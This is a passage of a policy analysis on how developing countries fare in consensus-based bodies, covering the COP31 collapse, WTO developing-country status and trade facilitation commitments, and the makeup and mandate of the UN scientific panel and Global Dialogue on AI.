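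The EU, Panama and several island nations refused to accept a COP31 text that left out fossil fuels, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). Saudi Arabia led the resistance to mentioning fossil fuels, and negotiators told Reuters that the absence of active US diplomacy had strengthened the Saudi position. Finance also made agreement harder. Carbon Brief reports that many developing countries were already unhappy about slow progress on finance, and the text did not settle the proposed adaptation target.

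Small states also complained about access. Negotiators from several continents said that Saudi officials met the presidency regularly while a small island state repeatedly had its meeting cancelled. The Turkish presidency denied favouring anyone.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give a different account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group, and rely partly on unnamed sources. They blame the EU for the collapse of a deal that many developing countries were ready to accept despite its weak terms on finance. They also report that several developing-country groups had not been consulted for days, and that some delegates suspected the presidency was talking only to rich countries.

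The two accounts disagree most sharply about numbers. MarineLink reports that about 130 countries backed a letter demanding a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support it. With only 198 parties, at least 32 countries would have to be in both counts. Probably some governments signed while the groups that spoke for them stayed opposed, or the organizers counted whole groups whose members had not all agreed.

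Poor countries got several technical decisions they wanted from the conference, but not the political statement or the money. Parties adopted a platform to help LDCs carry out their adaptation plans, along with decisions on technology and on help for workers and regions affected by the move to clean energy (as listed by Stiell).

### Consensus and small states

The parties decide by consensus because they never agreed on a voting rule. The convention's draft rules of procedure contain competing versions of one, and oil exporters opposed majority voting at the first conference in 1995. The parties have used the rest of the draft rules ever since.

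Ronald Sanders, a Caribbean diplomat, makes the case against consensus in The Voice St. Lucia's *Why Consensus Does Not Always Serve Small Countries* (2026). Sanders accepts that consensus gives small states a voice far beyond their economic weight, but argues that it also helps governments that want to delay. A rich country can go home without a deal and pay for its own flood defences, but an island that loses much of its infrastructure to one hurricane cannot. Vanuatu first proposed an insurance scheme for rising seas in 1991, and small states waited 31 years for agreement on a loss-and-damage fund.

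Antalya also offers evidence that consensus can protect developing states. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) records that the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize all objected to the pact, which then fell. The Marshall Islands opposed the support for oil and gas it saw in the text, so adding the missing words would not have been enough to win its support. Consensus let these states refuse a text they considered harmful, although it could not get them the one they wanted.

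Even that protection is weaker than a formal veto. In Cancún in 2010, the conference president declared a package adopted over Bolivia's objection. In Doha in 2012, another president overrode Russia's objection in the same way, and Russia responded by holding up one of the main negotiating bodies for its entire next session. Bolivia could do nothing comparable. Small states' objections count for more when a large power such as the EU also objects, as it did in Antalya.

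To test whether voting would have served the SIDS and LDCs better, the table applies three possible rules to the convention's 198 parties, assuming all vote. The two groups total 75 countries, because seven of the 39 SIDS are also among the 43 LDCs.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Can the SIDS block alone? | Can SIDS and LDCs block together? | Would 130 votes pass a text? |
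|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100 | 99 | No | No | Yes |
| Two-thirds | 132 | 67 | No | Yes | No |
| Three-quarters | 149 | 50 | No | Yes | No |

Under simple-majority voting, the 130 countries said to have backed the fossil-fuel letter could have won. But if 100 countries had been willing to accept the pact as it stood, they could have adopted it over the Marshall Islands' objection. A two-thirds or three-quarters rule would have left the letter's supporters at least two votes short. It would let SIDS and LDCs block a text if nearly all of them voted together, but they were divided in Antalya.

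Small states disagree about whether decisions should require consensus. Before the final session, Panama, which is not a small island developing state but sided with the islands, called for simple-majority votes whenever consensus fails. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that Tuvalu asked the conference to examine its options for voting. But Chatterjee and Kung report that several delegates from least developed countries and island states defended consensus in private meetings with the presidency because they feared decisions that would hurt their economies.

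The parties put off the question again. They suspended discussion of a proposal to allow votes as a last resort, which Papua New Guinea and Mexico first made in 2011, and carried a separate item on decision-making over to the next conference. That conference, in Ethiopia in 2027, will be the first COP in an LDC, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). On 3 December 2026 the convention's secretariat announced reforms such as more diplomacy between conferences, but the reforms did not end decision-making by consensus, as The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) reports.

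The convention allows one way around a blocking minority. Parties can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote, so if all 198 voted, 149 could approve a voting rule over the others' objections. The amendment would take effect only after three-quarters of the parties had ratified it, and it would bind only those that had.

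## Trade rules: self-declared developing status and duties tied to aid

All 166 WTO members sit on its General Council, which decides by consensus. Developing countries therefore don't have to compete for seats, and the dispute there is mainly about members' duties. The WTO calls the easier terms it gives developing countries "special and differential treatment".

Members declare for themselves whether they are developing countries, so roughly two-thirds of them can claim special treatment according to the Institute for International Trade, or more than three-quarters according to the British government.

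LDC status instead follows the UN list and brings extra benefits. For example, other WTO members must show restraint before starting a trade dispute with an LDC. The United Nations' *Special treatment regarding obligations and flexibilities under WTO rules* describes a 2024 decision that lets countries keep this protection for three years after they leave the list, so Laos will have it until late 2029.

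Self-declaration has limits, because a country that joins the WTO must negotiate its terms with existing members. When China joined in 2001, it had to accept a cap of 8.5% on certain farm subsidies instead of the usual 10% for developing members.

### What the provisions offer

The WTO says its agreements contain over 140 special-treatment provisions, while IISD's *WTO SDT Talks Consider Proposals on Technical Barriers to Trade, Customs Valuation* reports more than 150. The WTO secretariat sorts the provisions into six types.

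| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| More trade opportunities | Developed members may charge lower tariffs on developing countries' goods |
| Protection of developing countries' interests | Developed members must explore milder remedies before imposing anti-dumping duties that would hurt a developing country |
| Flexibility in the rules | A developing member short of foreign currency may temporarily restrict imports |
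| Longer transition periods | Developing members had five years to apply most intellectual property rules, and developed members had one |
| Technical assistance | Developed members must help with intellectual property laws, on request and on agreed terms |
| Provisions for LDCs only | LDCs are exempt from most intellectual property rules until July 2034 |

These types describe what each provision is for. Hegde and Wouters (2021), in *Special and Differential Treatment Under the World Trade Organization*, object that the types do not show a provision's legal effect, which varies widely. A longer deadline is easy to enforce, but under many other provisions developed members are only asked to make an effort or to pay attention.

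Two cases that India brought show the difference. The anti-dumping agreement requires developed members to give "special regard" to developing countries. In 2002 a WTO panel found that these words did not require the United States to take any particular action. The next sentence of the same article requires developed members to explore other remedies before applying duties. In 2000 another panel ruled that the European Communities broke that rule by not seriously considering India's offer to settle a bed linen case by other means.

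In 2001, ministers promised to make the provisions on special and differential treatment "more precise, effective and operational", according to the South Centre's *The WTO's Special and Differential Treatment Negotiations (Paragraph 44)* (2017). Progress has been slow. Members adopted a decision on the provisions for food safety and technical standards in March 2026, and another on technology transfer to LDCs in July. The WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) reports that they were still discussing proposals on import restrictions and customs valuation in late November.

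### The American challenge

In January 2019 the United States attacked self-declaration in a paper to the General Council, *An Undifferentiated WTO* (2019). It argued that all the rules applied to a few developed members and only some applied to everyone else. It also complained that every negotiation had come to be about setting high standards for a few members and exempting many others (reproduced in International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *Development Status at the WTO*, 2019).

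A month later the United States proposed that a member should give up special treatment in current and future negotiations if it met any one of four tests:

- it belonged to the OECD or had begun the process of joining
- it belonged to the G20, a group of large economies
- the World Bank classed it as a high-income country
- it accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods.

*Why the US Proposals on Development will Affect all Developing Countries* (Kwa and Lunenborg, 2019) reports that the tests would have excluded 34 members with 53.6% of the world's people. In July, President Trump's *Memorandum on Reforming Developing-Country Status in the World Trade Organization* ordered US officials to use "all available means" to change the system. Chatham House described the order as a 90-day ultimatum.

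Several governments gave way and promised not to seek special treatment in future negotiations. Taiwan had already done so in 2018. Brazil made a similar promise in March 2019 in exchange for US support for its bid to join the OECD, and Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica followed. None of them had to give up the rights it already held.

China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied with a joint paper in February 2019, and six more countries had signed it by March. In the text that Third World Network published, they argued that developing countries had bargained for the provisions, which were "not gifts granted by developed Members". They also objected that a country with a large economy can still be poor. India's output per person was then about $2,000 a year, roughly a thirtieth of the US figure.

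Developing countries also point to their limited institutional capacity. A government with few customs officers and trade lawyers may be unable to apply a complicated rule even if it wants to. According to the WTO (2026), members have had to streamline meetings in the current reform talks because smaller delegations cannot keep up.

The American tests produced some odd results. They would have excluded India, because it belongs to the G20, but not the Dominican Republic, where output per person was about four times as high. The joint paper's defence of self-declaration is less convincing for rich members such as Singapore.

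The dispute was hard to settle partly because one side looked at income per person, which shows how easily a country can bear a duty, and the other looked at the country's share of trade, which shows how much its exemption affects others. China is the hardest case because it is both a middle-income country and the world's largest exporter.

### What China gave up and what it kept

On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China set out the details in a position paper the next day. As Kanth (2025), in *Trade*, reports, it kept:

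- its status as a developing member
- its rights under existing WTO agreements, including the terms on which it joined
- any special terms already agreed with other members in current negotiations
- its status in every other international organization and treaty.

The announcement would therefore not settle whether China counted as a developing country in an AI council, where its classification could decide which group had a majority.

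WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala called the decision "a pivotal moment", according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025). Several negotiators told Kanth that it might matter little because few negotiations were taking place. China had also declined special treatment in some earlier talks, including those on regulating services. In the negotiations on fishing subsidies, where its status matters because of its huge fleet, it would do so only if other members first addressed its "core concerns".

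Lenk concludes in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* that China can no longer demand easier terms in new agreements. That is true politically, but China's promise to forgo them was unilateral, and no WTO rule prevents a later government from reversing it. The Standard's *China says it won't change developing country status but will forgo benefits* reports that the United States had wanted China to renounce the benefits completely.

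### The reform talks in 2026

Ministers discussed WTO reform in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 without a meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). The positions that members brought there had moved little since 2019. Naidu (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, compares their written submissions:

| Member or group | Position on who should qualify |
|---|---|
| United States | Large traders should not keep special treatment forever |
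| European Union | Treatment should follow objective criteria and need, and should end in time |
| United Kingdom | Members should opt out voluntarily, in a legally binding register |
| Paraguay | Self-declaration without objective criteria makes agreement on new rules impossible |
| China | Voluntary opt-outs are acceptable |
| African, Caribbean and Pacific Group | Voluntary opt-outs are welcome if they create no obligation for others |
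| African Group | No country should lose its status because of an arbitrary income test |

Developing countries disagree among themselves as well as with rich ones. Paraguay complains that the present system lumps together developing countries with very different capacities. The African Group replies that income figures do not capture weaknesses such as dependence on a few commodities.

Voluntary opt-outs come closest to common ground. They would let wealthier developing members give up special treatment one at a time without a new definition of "developing", but a member with much to lose would have little reason to volunteer.

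Members also disagree about who gets a seat. The EU proposed a smaller body to steer the General Council's work. The African Group and Paraguay objected that small groups with decision-making powers would benefit large delegations. LDCs asked for documents and listening rooms with interpretation if any smaller format is used.

Four ambassadors have been coordinating the reform talks since June. Their August reports describe strong opposition to income thresholds and development indices, according to Kanth's *WTO* (2026). In October, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) suggested that members were mostly keeping the discussion going until political conditions allowed real progress. On 30 November, Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive negotiations had not resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*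 (2026). The next ministerial conference is in 2028.

Self-declaration let the WTO begin work in 1995 without a dispute over which countries were developing. But because members decide by consensus, those that would lose that status can block any new test for it. The climate convention's fixed lists are hard to change for a similar reason, although its negotiators had to agree at the start on which countries to list.

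### Customs duties sorted one by one

In 2013 WTO members tried another approach in the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which aims to speed goods through customs. It took effect in 2017, and 162 members have ratified it. Countries still declare themselves developing, but the status no longer brings the same delay for every duty. Each developing member or LDC goes through the agreement and puts every provision into one of three categories:

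- Category A: duties it can meet as soon as the agreement takes effect, or a year later for an LDC.
- Category B: duties it can meet by a later date that it chooses.
- Category C: duties for which it needs both more time and outside help.

For Category C, the member lists the help it needs and gives a provisional date for carrying out each provision. It then reports on its arrangements with donors and sets a final date. If it expects to miss that date, it can warn the other members and take up to 18 more months without their approval, or up to three more years if it is a least developed country. If it needs longer and the other members refuse, five independent experts examine its case. A member that still lacks the capacity to carry out a provision does not have to do so until it acquires that capacity.

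China put 94% of the provisions in Category A and none in Category C. It carried out its four Category B provisions ahead of schedule, including a single window, where traders submit all their border documents in one place. A large economy claiming to need help with basic customs work would have had to do so publicly for each provision.

By contrast, another developing member's commitments covered 46.2% of the agreement by December 2026, with 11.8% under Category A, 24.4% under Category B and 10.1% under Category C (WTO, 2026). Its remaining Category C dates run until December 2035, almost 19 years after the agreement took effect. One country's dates extend to 2040 (WTO, 2026), while another country has reached 97.5% coverage, including 29 percentage points under Category C.

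The table gives the rate for all WTO members and for LDCs. The early figure comes from tralac's *WTO members take stock of progress on implementing Trade Facilitation Agreement* and the later ones from the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026).

| | Early count | End of 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 60.4% | 71.6% | 89.6% |
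| LDCs | 21.6% | 34.2% | 72.3% |

These rates measure the commitments that members have notified to the WTO, so they rose partly because scheduled dates arrived. They do not prove that every border post has changed its practice. But members also reported concrete improvements for the 2026 review, including one crossing where the time fell from 72 hours to 30 minutes. By then, 23 members had notified 159 measures ahead of schedule.

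### When the aid does not arrive

The agreement ties Category C duties to aid but sets no amount that donors must give. Donors agree to help on terms they negotiate with each recipient. A separate fund, the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility, gives grants to members that cannot find another donor.

In 2025 the facility approved six of 13 eligible applications for grants to carry out measures, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement*. Because of its budget, it planned to spend 2026 managing existing grants and advising members. In October several groups of developing countries said they were worried about its future, according to the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026).

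The shortage comes as about a third of all Category C measures fall due, between 2026 and 2030, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Advance Review of Trade Facilitation Agreement Implementation*. Members finished their review on 4 December 2026 and made 19 recommendations, including better data on which needs remain unmet, but did not promise more money.

Even so, thirteen developing members and LDCs have carried out 41 Category C measures with their own resources. They had good reason to, because faster customs clearance helps a country's own traders whether or not its neighbours do the same.

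Governments would have a different incentive if a duty required them to restrict a profitable industry. A government that disliked the restriction could place the duty in Category C, ask for expensive help and wait. Donors could not easily tell whether it lacked capacity or was reluctant, and if they refused to pay, the duty would remain suspended.

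## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who report each year on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting, open to all UN members, where the panel presents its report. Neither body can make rules, and both are limited to non-military AI. In September 2024 world leaders had agreed to set them up as part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement.

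States have no seats on the panel, so governments argued mainly about who would choose the experts and whether states would supervise them.

### From first draft to resolution

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, starting from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper summarized early consultations and suggested open nominations under a selection committee. The plan then changed several times in six months.

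| Text (2025) | Who would appoint the experts | Body of states | Main geographic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, General Assembly elects 40 advisers | None | Advisers' seats split equally among the five regional groups |
| First revision, 15 May | A 20-member appointment committee | Plenary on AI | Five officers, apparently one from each region |
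| Second revision, 4 June | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list of 40 | None | General aim of balance |
| Third revision, 24 June | As in June's earlier text | None | At most two experts of one nationality |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Unchanged | None | No nationality limit |
| Resolution, 26 August | Unchanged | None | At most two experts of one nationality |

The zero draft had the firmest regional rule, but applied it to the weaker of two committees, the 40 advisers, who would only have contributed to reports led by the 20 experts. The draft set no regional quota for the experts. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced the clauses with its comments (ICC, 2025).

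The May revision proposed a plenary of states that would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The plenary would also have elected half of the committee that appointed the experts, and the Secretary-General would have picked the other half.

Less than three weeks later, negotiators dropped both the plenary and the committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The new text, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), would have the Secretary-General recommend a closed list of candidates for the General Assembly to appoint.

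Governments kept adjusting the limits on the Secretary-General's choice of experts. The third revision of the draft resolution introduced a limit on experts of the same nationality. The fourth replaced it with a limit on experts from the same institution and cut a clause requiring the Secretary-General to give due consideration to states' nominations. The final resolution restored that clause and applied both limits.

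The wording on help for developing countries became more detailed but no firmer. The February paper called for "active measures" to support their participation in the Dialogue. By March, the text instead invited donors to make voluntary contributions. The third revision added high-performance computing and related skills to the Dialogue's topics, and stated that the panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to UN capacity-building work. In the final text, the General Assembly only "encourages" UN agencies to take the two bodies' work into account, within the agencies' existing resources. The WTO's experience with "special regard" shows that wording this loose is hard to enforce.

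### Whether governments should guide the experts

In June 2025 the G77 and China refused to support the draft then under discussion, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) by Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy. The G77 and China wanted arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and they insisted that member states should come first in AI governance.

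Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc asked for more say in nominating experts and for a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. Developed countries, he says, strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

The argument for a link is that governments are more likely to act on findings from a body they helped direct. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary, while scientists are responsible for the evidence. A country with few AI researchers could use such a process to put its concerns on the agenda.

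The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of assessments, and government approval has become harder as climate politics have worsened. An AI report on that schedule would be out of date by the time it was published. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call governments' line-by-line approval of the summary the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence. Some campaigners distrusted companies as much as states, and ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) asked for safeguards against both.

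*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise that drew on the IAEA board. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms to approve the experts and the annual report. One option was to give each region three or four seats and leave the rest open. By custom, the leading AI countries would also have seats. If all 193 UN members took equal turns, each would serve three years in every 14 or 15, much as on the IAEA board.

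The proposed voting rule helps explain why developed countries were wary of a council. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, could rewrite the experts' text. If seats had matched shares of UN membership, the G77 would have held about 28 seats.

The final resolution is closer to the developed countries' position. States can nominate candidates, the General Assembly appoints the panel, and the co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year, but no government approves the report. Dropping the plenary also left the AI panel without a body like the IPCC's plenary of states, which decides the rules of procedure. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague text.

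### The final rules

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. Its main rules for the panel appear in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

- The 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must disclose conflicts of interest and cannot be UN employees.
- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people for their expertise and range of disciplines, with geographical and gender balance. The choice must take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development.
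- No more than two experts may have the same nationality or the same affiliation.
- The experts elect two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They may also elect as many as three vice-chairs.

Only the co-chair rule reserves a place for a developing country, and the resolution does not define "developing country". It sets no minimum number of experts from any region or from the LDCs. The nationality limit alone would have allowed a panel drawn from as few as 20 countries.

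The zero draft allowed experts to serve a second term and staggered the first terms for continuity. The final text does neither, and the terms of all 40 experts end on 11 February 2029.

Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China at the adoption, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its demands for capacity-building and meaningful participation. The United Nations reported that the European Union welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence.

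### Who the experts are

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The 40 members are 19 women and 21 men. The table sorts them by nationality, using the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and shows how many members each region would have had under the equal split in the zero draft.

| Regional group | Experts | Share of panel | Share of UN members | Equal split |
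|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 8 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 38% | 15% | 8 |

The Western group's share of panel seats is more than twice its share of UN membership. Dividing the seats equally among the regional groups would have taken seven from the Western group and two from Asia-Pacific. Eastern Europe would have gained five and Latin America and the Caribbean four, but Africa, which has most of the LDCs, would have gained none.

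Half the panel's experts come from developing countries, defined as the G77, China and Mexico. Four are from LDCs (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda) and three from SIDS (Cabo Verde, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Singapore). LDCs make up 22% of UN members but only 10% of the panel.

The experts have 37 nationalities between them. China, Germany and the United States have two experts each, the most the resolution allows. Princeton and ETH Zurich also reach the limit of two.

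Eight of the panel's experts have posts at universities in the United States, although only two are American. Of the 20 from developing countries, at least seven hold professorships in Europe or North America, including four of the eight Africans. One of the seven is Maria Ressa, who also co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler.

Only one of the four LDC nationals, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda, clearly has her main job in her home country. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, from Ethiopia, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, teaches at Princeton. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre in his home country, Burkina Faso, so an expert who works abroad may still have close ties at home.

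Oweke also counts four experts whose primary jobs are at big US technology firms. They appear to be Tadesse and the experts from France, Germany and Italy, who work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Governments from both the Global North and South wanted to protect the panel from company influence, but the resolution requires only that experts disclose their interests.

### The appointment vote

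The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (the United States and Paraguay), with 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the reasons governments offered.

The United States, which had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the Inquirer, the US delegate said the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

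Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at state-owned Sberbank. Members voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him without opposing the other 39 experts.

Opposition to the appointments did not divide rich countries from poor ones. Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the G77, while the EU, Canada, Australia and South Korea welcomed them. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, and Iran also called for more attention to developing countries.

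### The panel's first months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as co-chairs. It had about four months to write its *Preliminary Report* (2026), which it intended as a shared body of evidence for all UN members.

Tucker and colleagues doubt that the report gives enough space to developing countries' concerns. They write that it emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the inequalities caused by existing systems in much less depth. They suspect that these priorities match the research interests of the panel's most prominent members, but outsiders cannot check this because the panel has not published how it chose topics. If they are right, developing countries had less than half the influence over the agenda, even though half the experts came from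 those countries.

Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's funding. The panel's report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, but not the amounts they gave or any conditions. The resolution provided no new UN money, so the panel depends partly on voluntary contributions from rich donors, as the IAEA's technical cooperation does. Tucker and colleagues found no evidence that donors had influenced the report, but they recommend pooled funding so that no government's contribution pays for a particular piece of work.

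Governments also tried to limit the UN's influence. Oweke reports that they did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The resolution therefore called for support from across the UN system. In practice, the office coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from two other UN agencies, but the UN says it neither directs the experts nor reviews their findings.

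### The Global Dialogue

Every state may speak at the Dialogue each year, so no state needs a reserved seat or has to wait for a turn. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part. The meeting lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

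Each participant gets little time to speak because there are so many. The Geneva programme in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* set aside two hours for one segment of government statements, which would have given each of the 193 UN members 37 seconds if all had spoken. In an earlier UN plan, *Global dialogue draft theme and structures*, the organizers invited states to speak on behalf of regional groups. Group statements save time but favour states whose views match their group's.

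The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Under the fourth revision, governments would have negotiated a declaration instead. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when members may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

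Delegations from poorer countries have no guaranteed travel money. The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for these delegations' travel and to make the contributions public. A small delegation may also have to choose between the Dialogue and other UN meetings held around the same time.

A larger fund for AI capacity-building is still a proposal. IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* mentions a report by Secretary-General António Guterres on voluntary ways to pay for it. In February 2026 Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to give developing countries basic skills, data and affordable computing power. The ozone treaty's fund, whose donors contribute according to an agreed scale, took almost 30 years to approve that much. The climate loss-and-damage fund relies on voluntary pledges, which donors have been slow to pay.

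### Different demands from developing countries

At the UN in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. Developing countries broadly agreed that they wanted access to the technology but disagreed about international rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main statements.

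Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that AI will affect every state, so every state should have the chance to shape its rules. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DR Congo) backed the Dialogue and the proposed fund. She also linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which DR Congo produces more of than any other country. At a Security Council meeting on AI, DR Congo's foreign minister said developing countries should not simply receive standards that they had little part in writing.

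Pakistan worried that safety rules might shut out latecomers. Two days after Finland and Norway appealed for control of frontier models, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar took seriously the calls to slow development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Non-aligned states have made a similar complaint about nuclear export controls since the 1970s.

Nigeria was more impatient with talk of AI's dangers, and Vice President Kashim Shettima told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance and promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents. India defended each country's right to develop its own models and policies, and offered to work with the global South on AI.

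All six countries belong to the G77, but they would probably vote differently from one another on a treaty that restricted advanced AI. Barbados might accept strict rules if it had helped to write them. Argentina seems likely to oppose such rules no matter who wrote them. A single seat for developing countries could go to either state, so which one gets it might matter more than whether the seat exists.

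### The vote on Russia's draft

A vote in late November 2026 on a Russian draft resolution showed that the G77 is far from acting as a bloc on AI. The vote took place in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development, and covers support for the panel and the Dialogue. In *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026), a Russian state media report, a Russian diplomat presents the resolution as a stand against domination by a few countries and corporations.

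The committee approved the text by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release quoted in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Век's *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. Russia and Mexico, which are not in the G77, both supported the draft, so at most 77 of the group's 134 members voted for it.

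Opponents objected mostly to the process. The European Union said the draft tried to influence the review of the Global Digital Compact before substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their concerns were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Paraguay voted no again. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

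Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in making AI and in setting its rules. Zambia, an LDC, abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries and LDCs to take a meaningful part in the New York Dialogue. Zambia already has the right to attend and speak, but five months before the meeting it had no guarantee that countries like it could afford to do so.

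### Seats without expertise at home

Some critics argue that reserved seats do little for a government that has no AI specialists. Its delegate would have to judge technical evidence without help, and might follow a powerful ally or whoever supplied the briefing. The difficulties of small delegations at the Security Council and the WTO give this argument some support.

The panel is partly an attempt to solve this problem by giving every government, from Zambia's to Britain's, the same assessment at the same time. But an annual summary of published research would be much less useful to a council that had to decide within days whether a company had broken a rule. Such a council would probably rely on confidential evidence about one system, and its members would need people who could question that evidence. Even the panel depends heavily on tests and forecasts from AI developers and groups close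 to them, according to Tucker and colleagues.

The applications to the panel suggest that a lack of people is only part of the shortage. Candidates came from more than 140 countries, although some may not have been qualified. Several of those selected from poorer countries have made their careers abroad. A government with no specialists could appoint a citizen living overseas as an adviser, or share advisers with its neighbours, much as the African members of the Security Council take common positions. It would still need civil servants at home to turn the advice into instructions.

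A government without the technical knowledge to test a model can still judge how to divide costs, which countries should get access to a safe system, or whether a delay would harm its economy. These are also the questions on which its interests are most likely to differ from those of the countries that build AI.

The lack of expertise is therefore a better reason to pay for staff than to withhold seats. The ozone fund pays for a small office in each recipient's government, so the country has officials who know the subject even in years when it is not on the committee. Resolution 79/325 has no provision for such offices. It encourages donors to help with travel, which could bring a Zambian delegate to New York for two days but would not pay anyone in Lusaka to work on AI for the rest of the year.

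## The Shanghai AI organization and the Council of Europe convention

Two AI initiatives are based on treaties, unlike the UN panel and Dialogue. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026, and most of its members are developing countries. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. It adopted a convention on AI in May 2024, and rich countries did most of the negotiating.

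### Who takes part

Representatives of 29 states signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). CCTV's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more that signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the total had reached 38, according to Xinhua.

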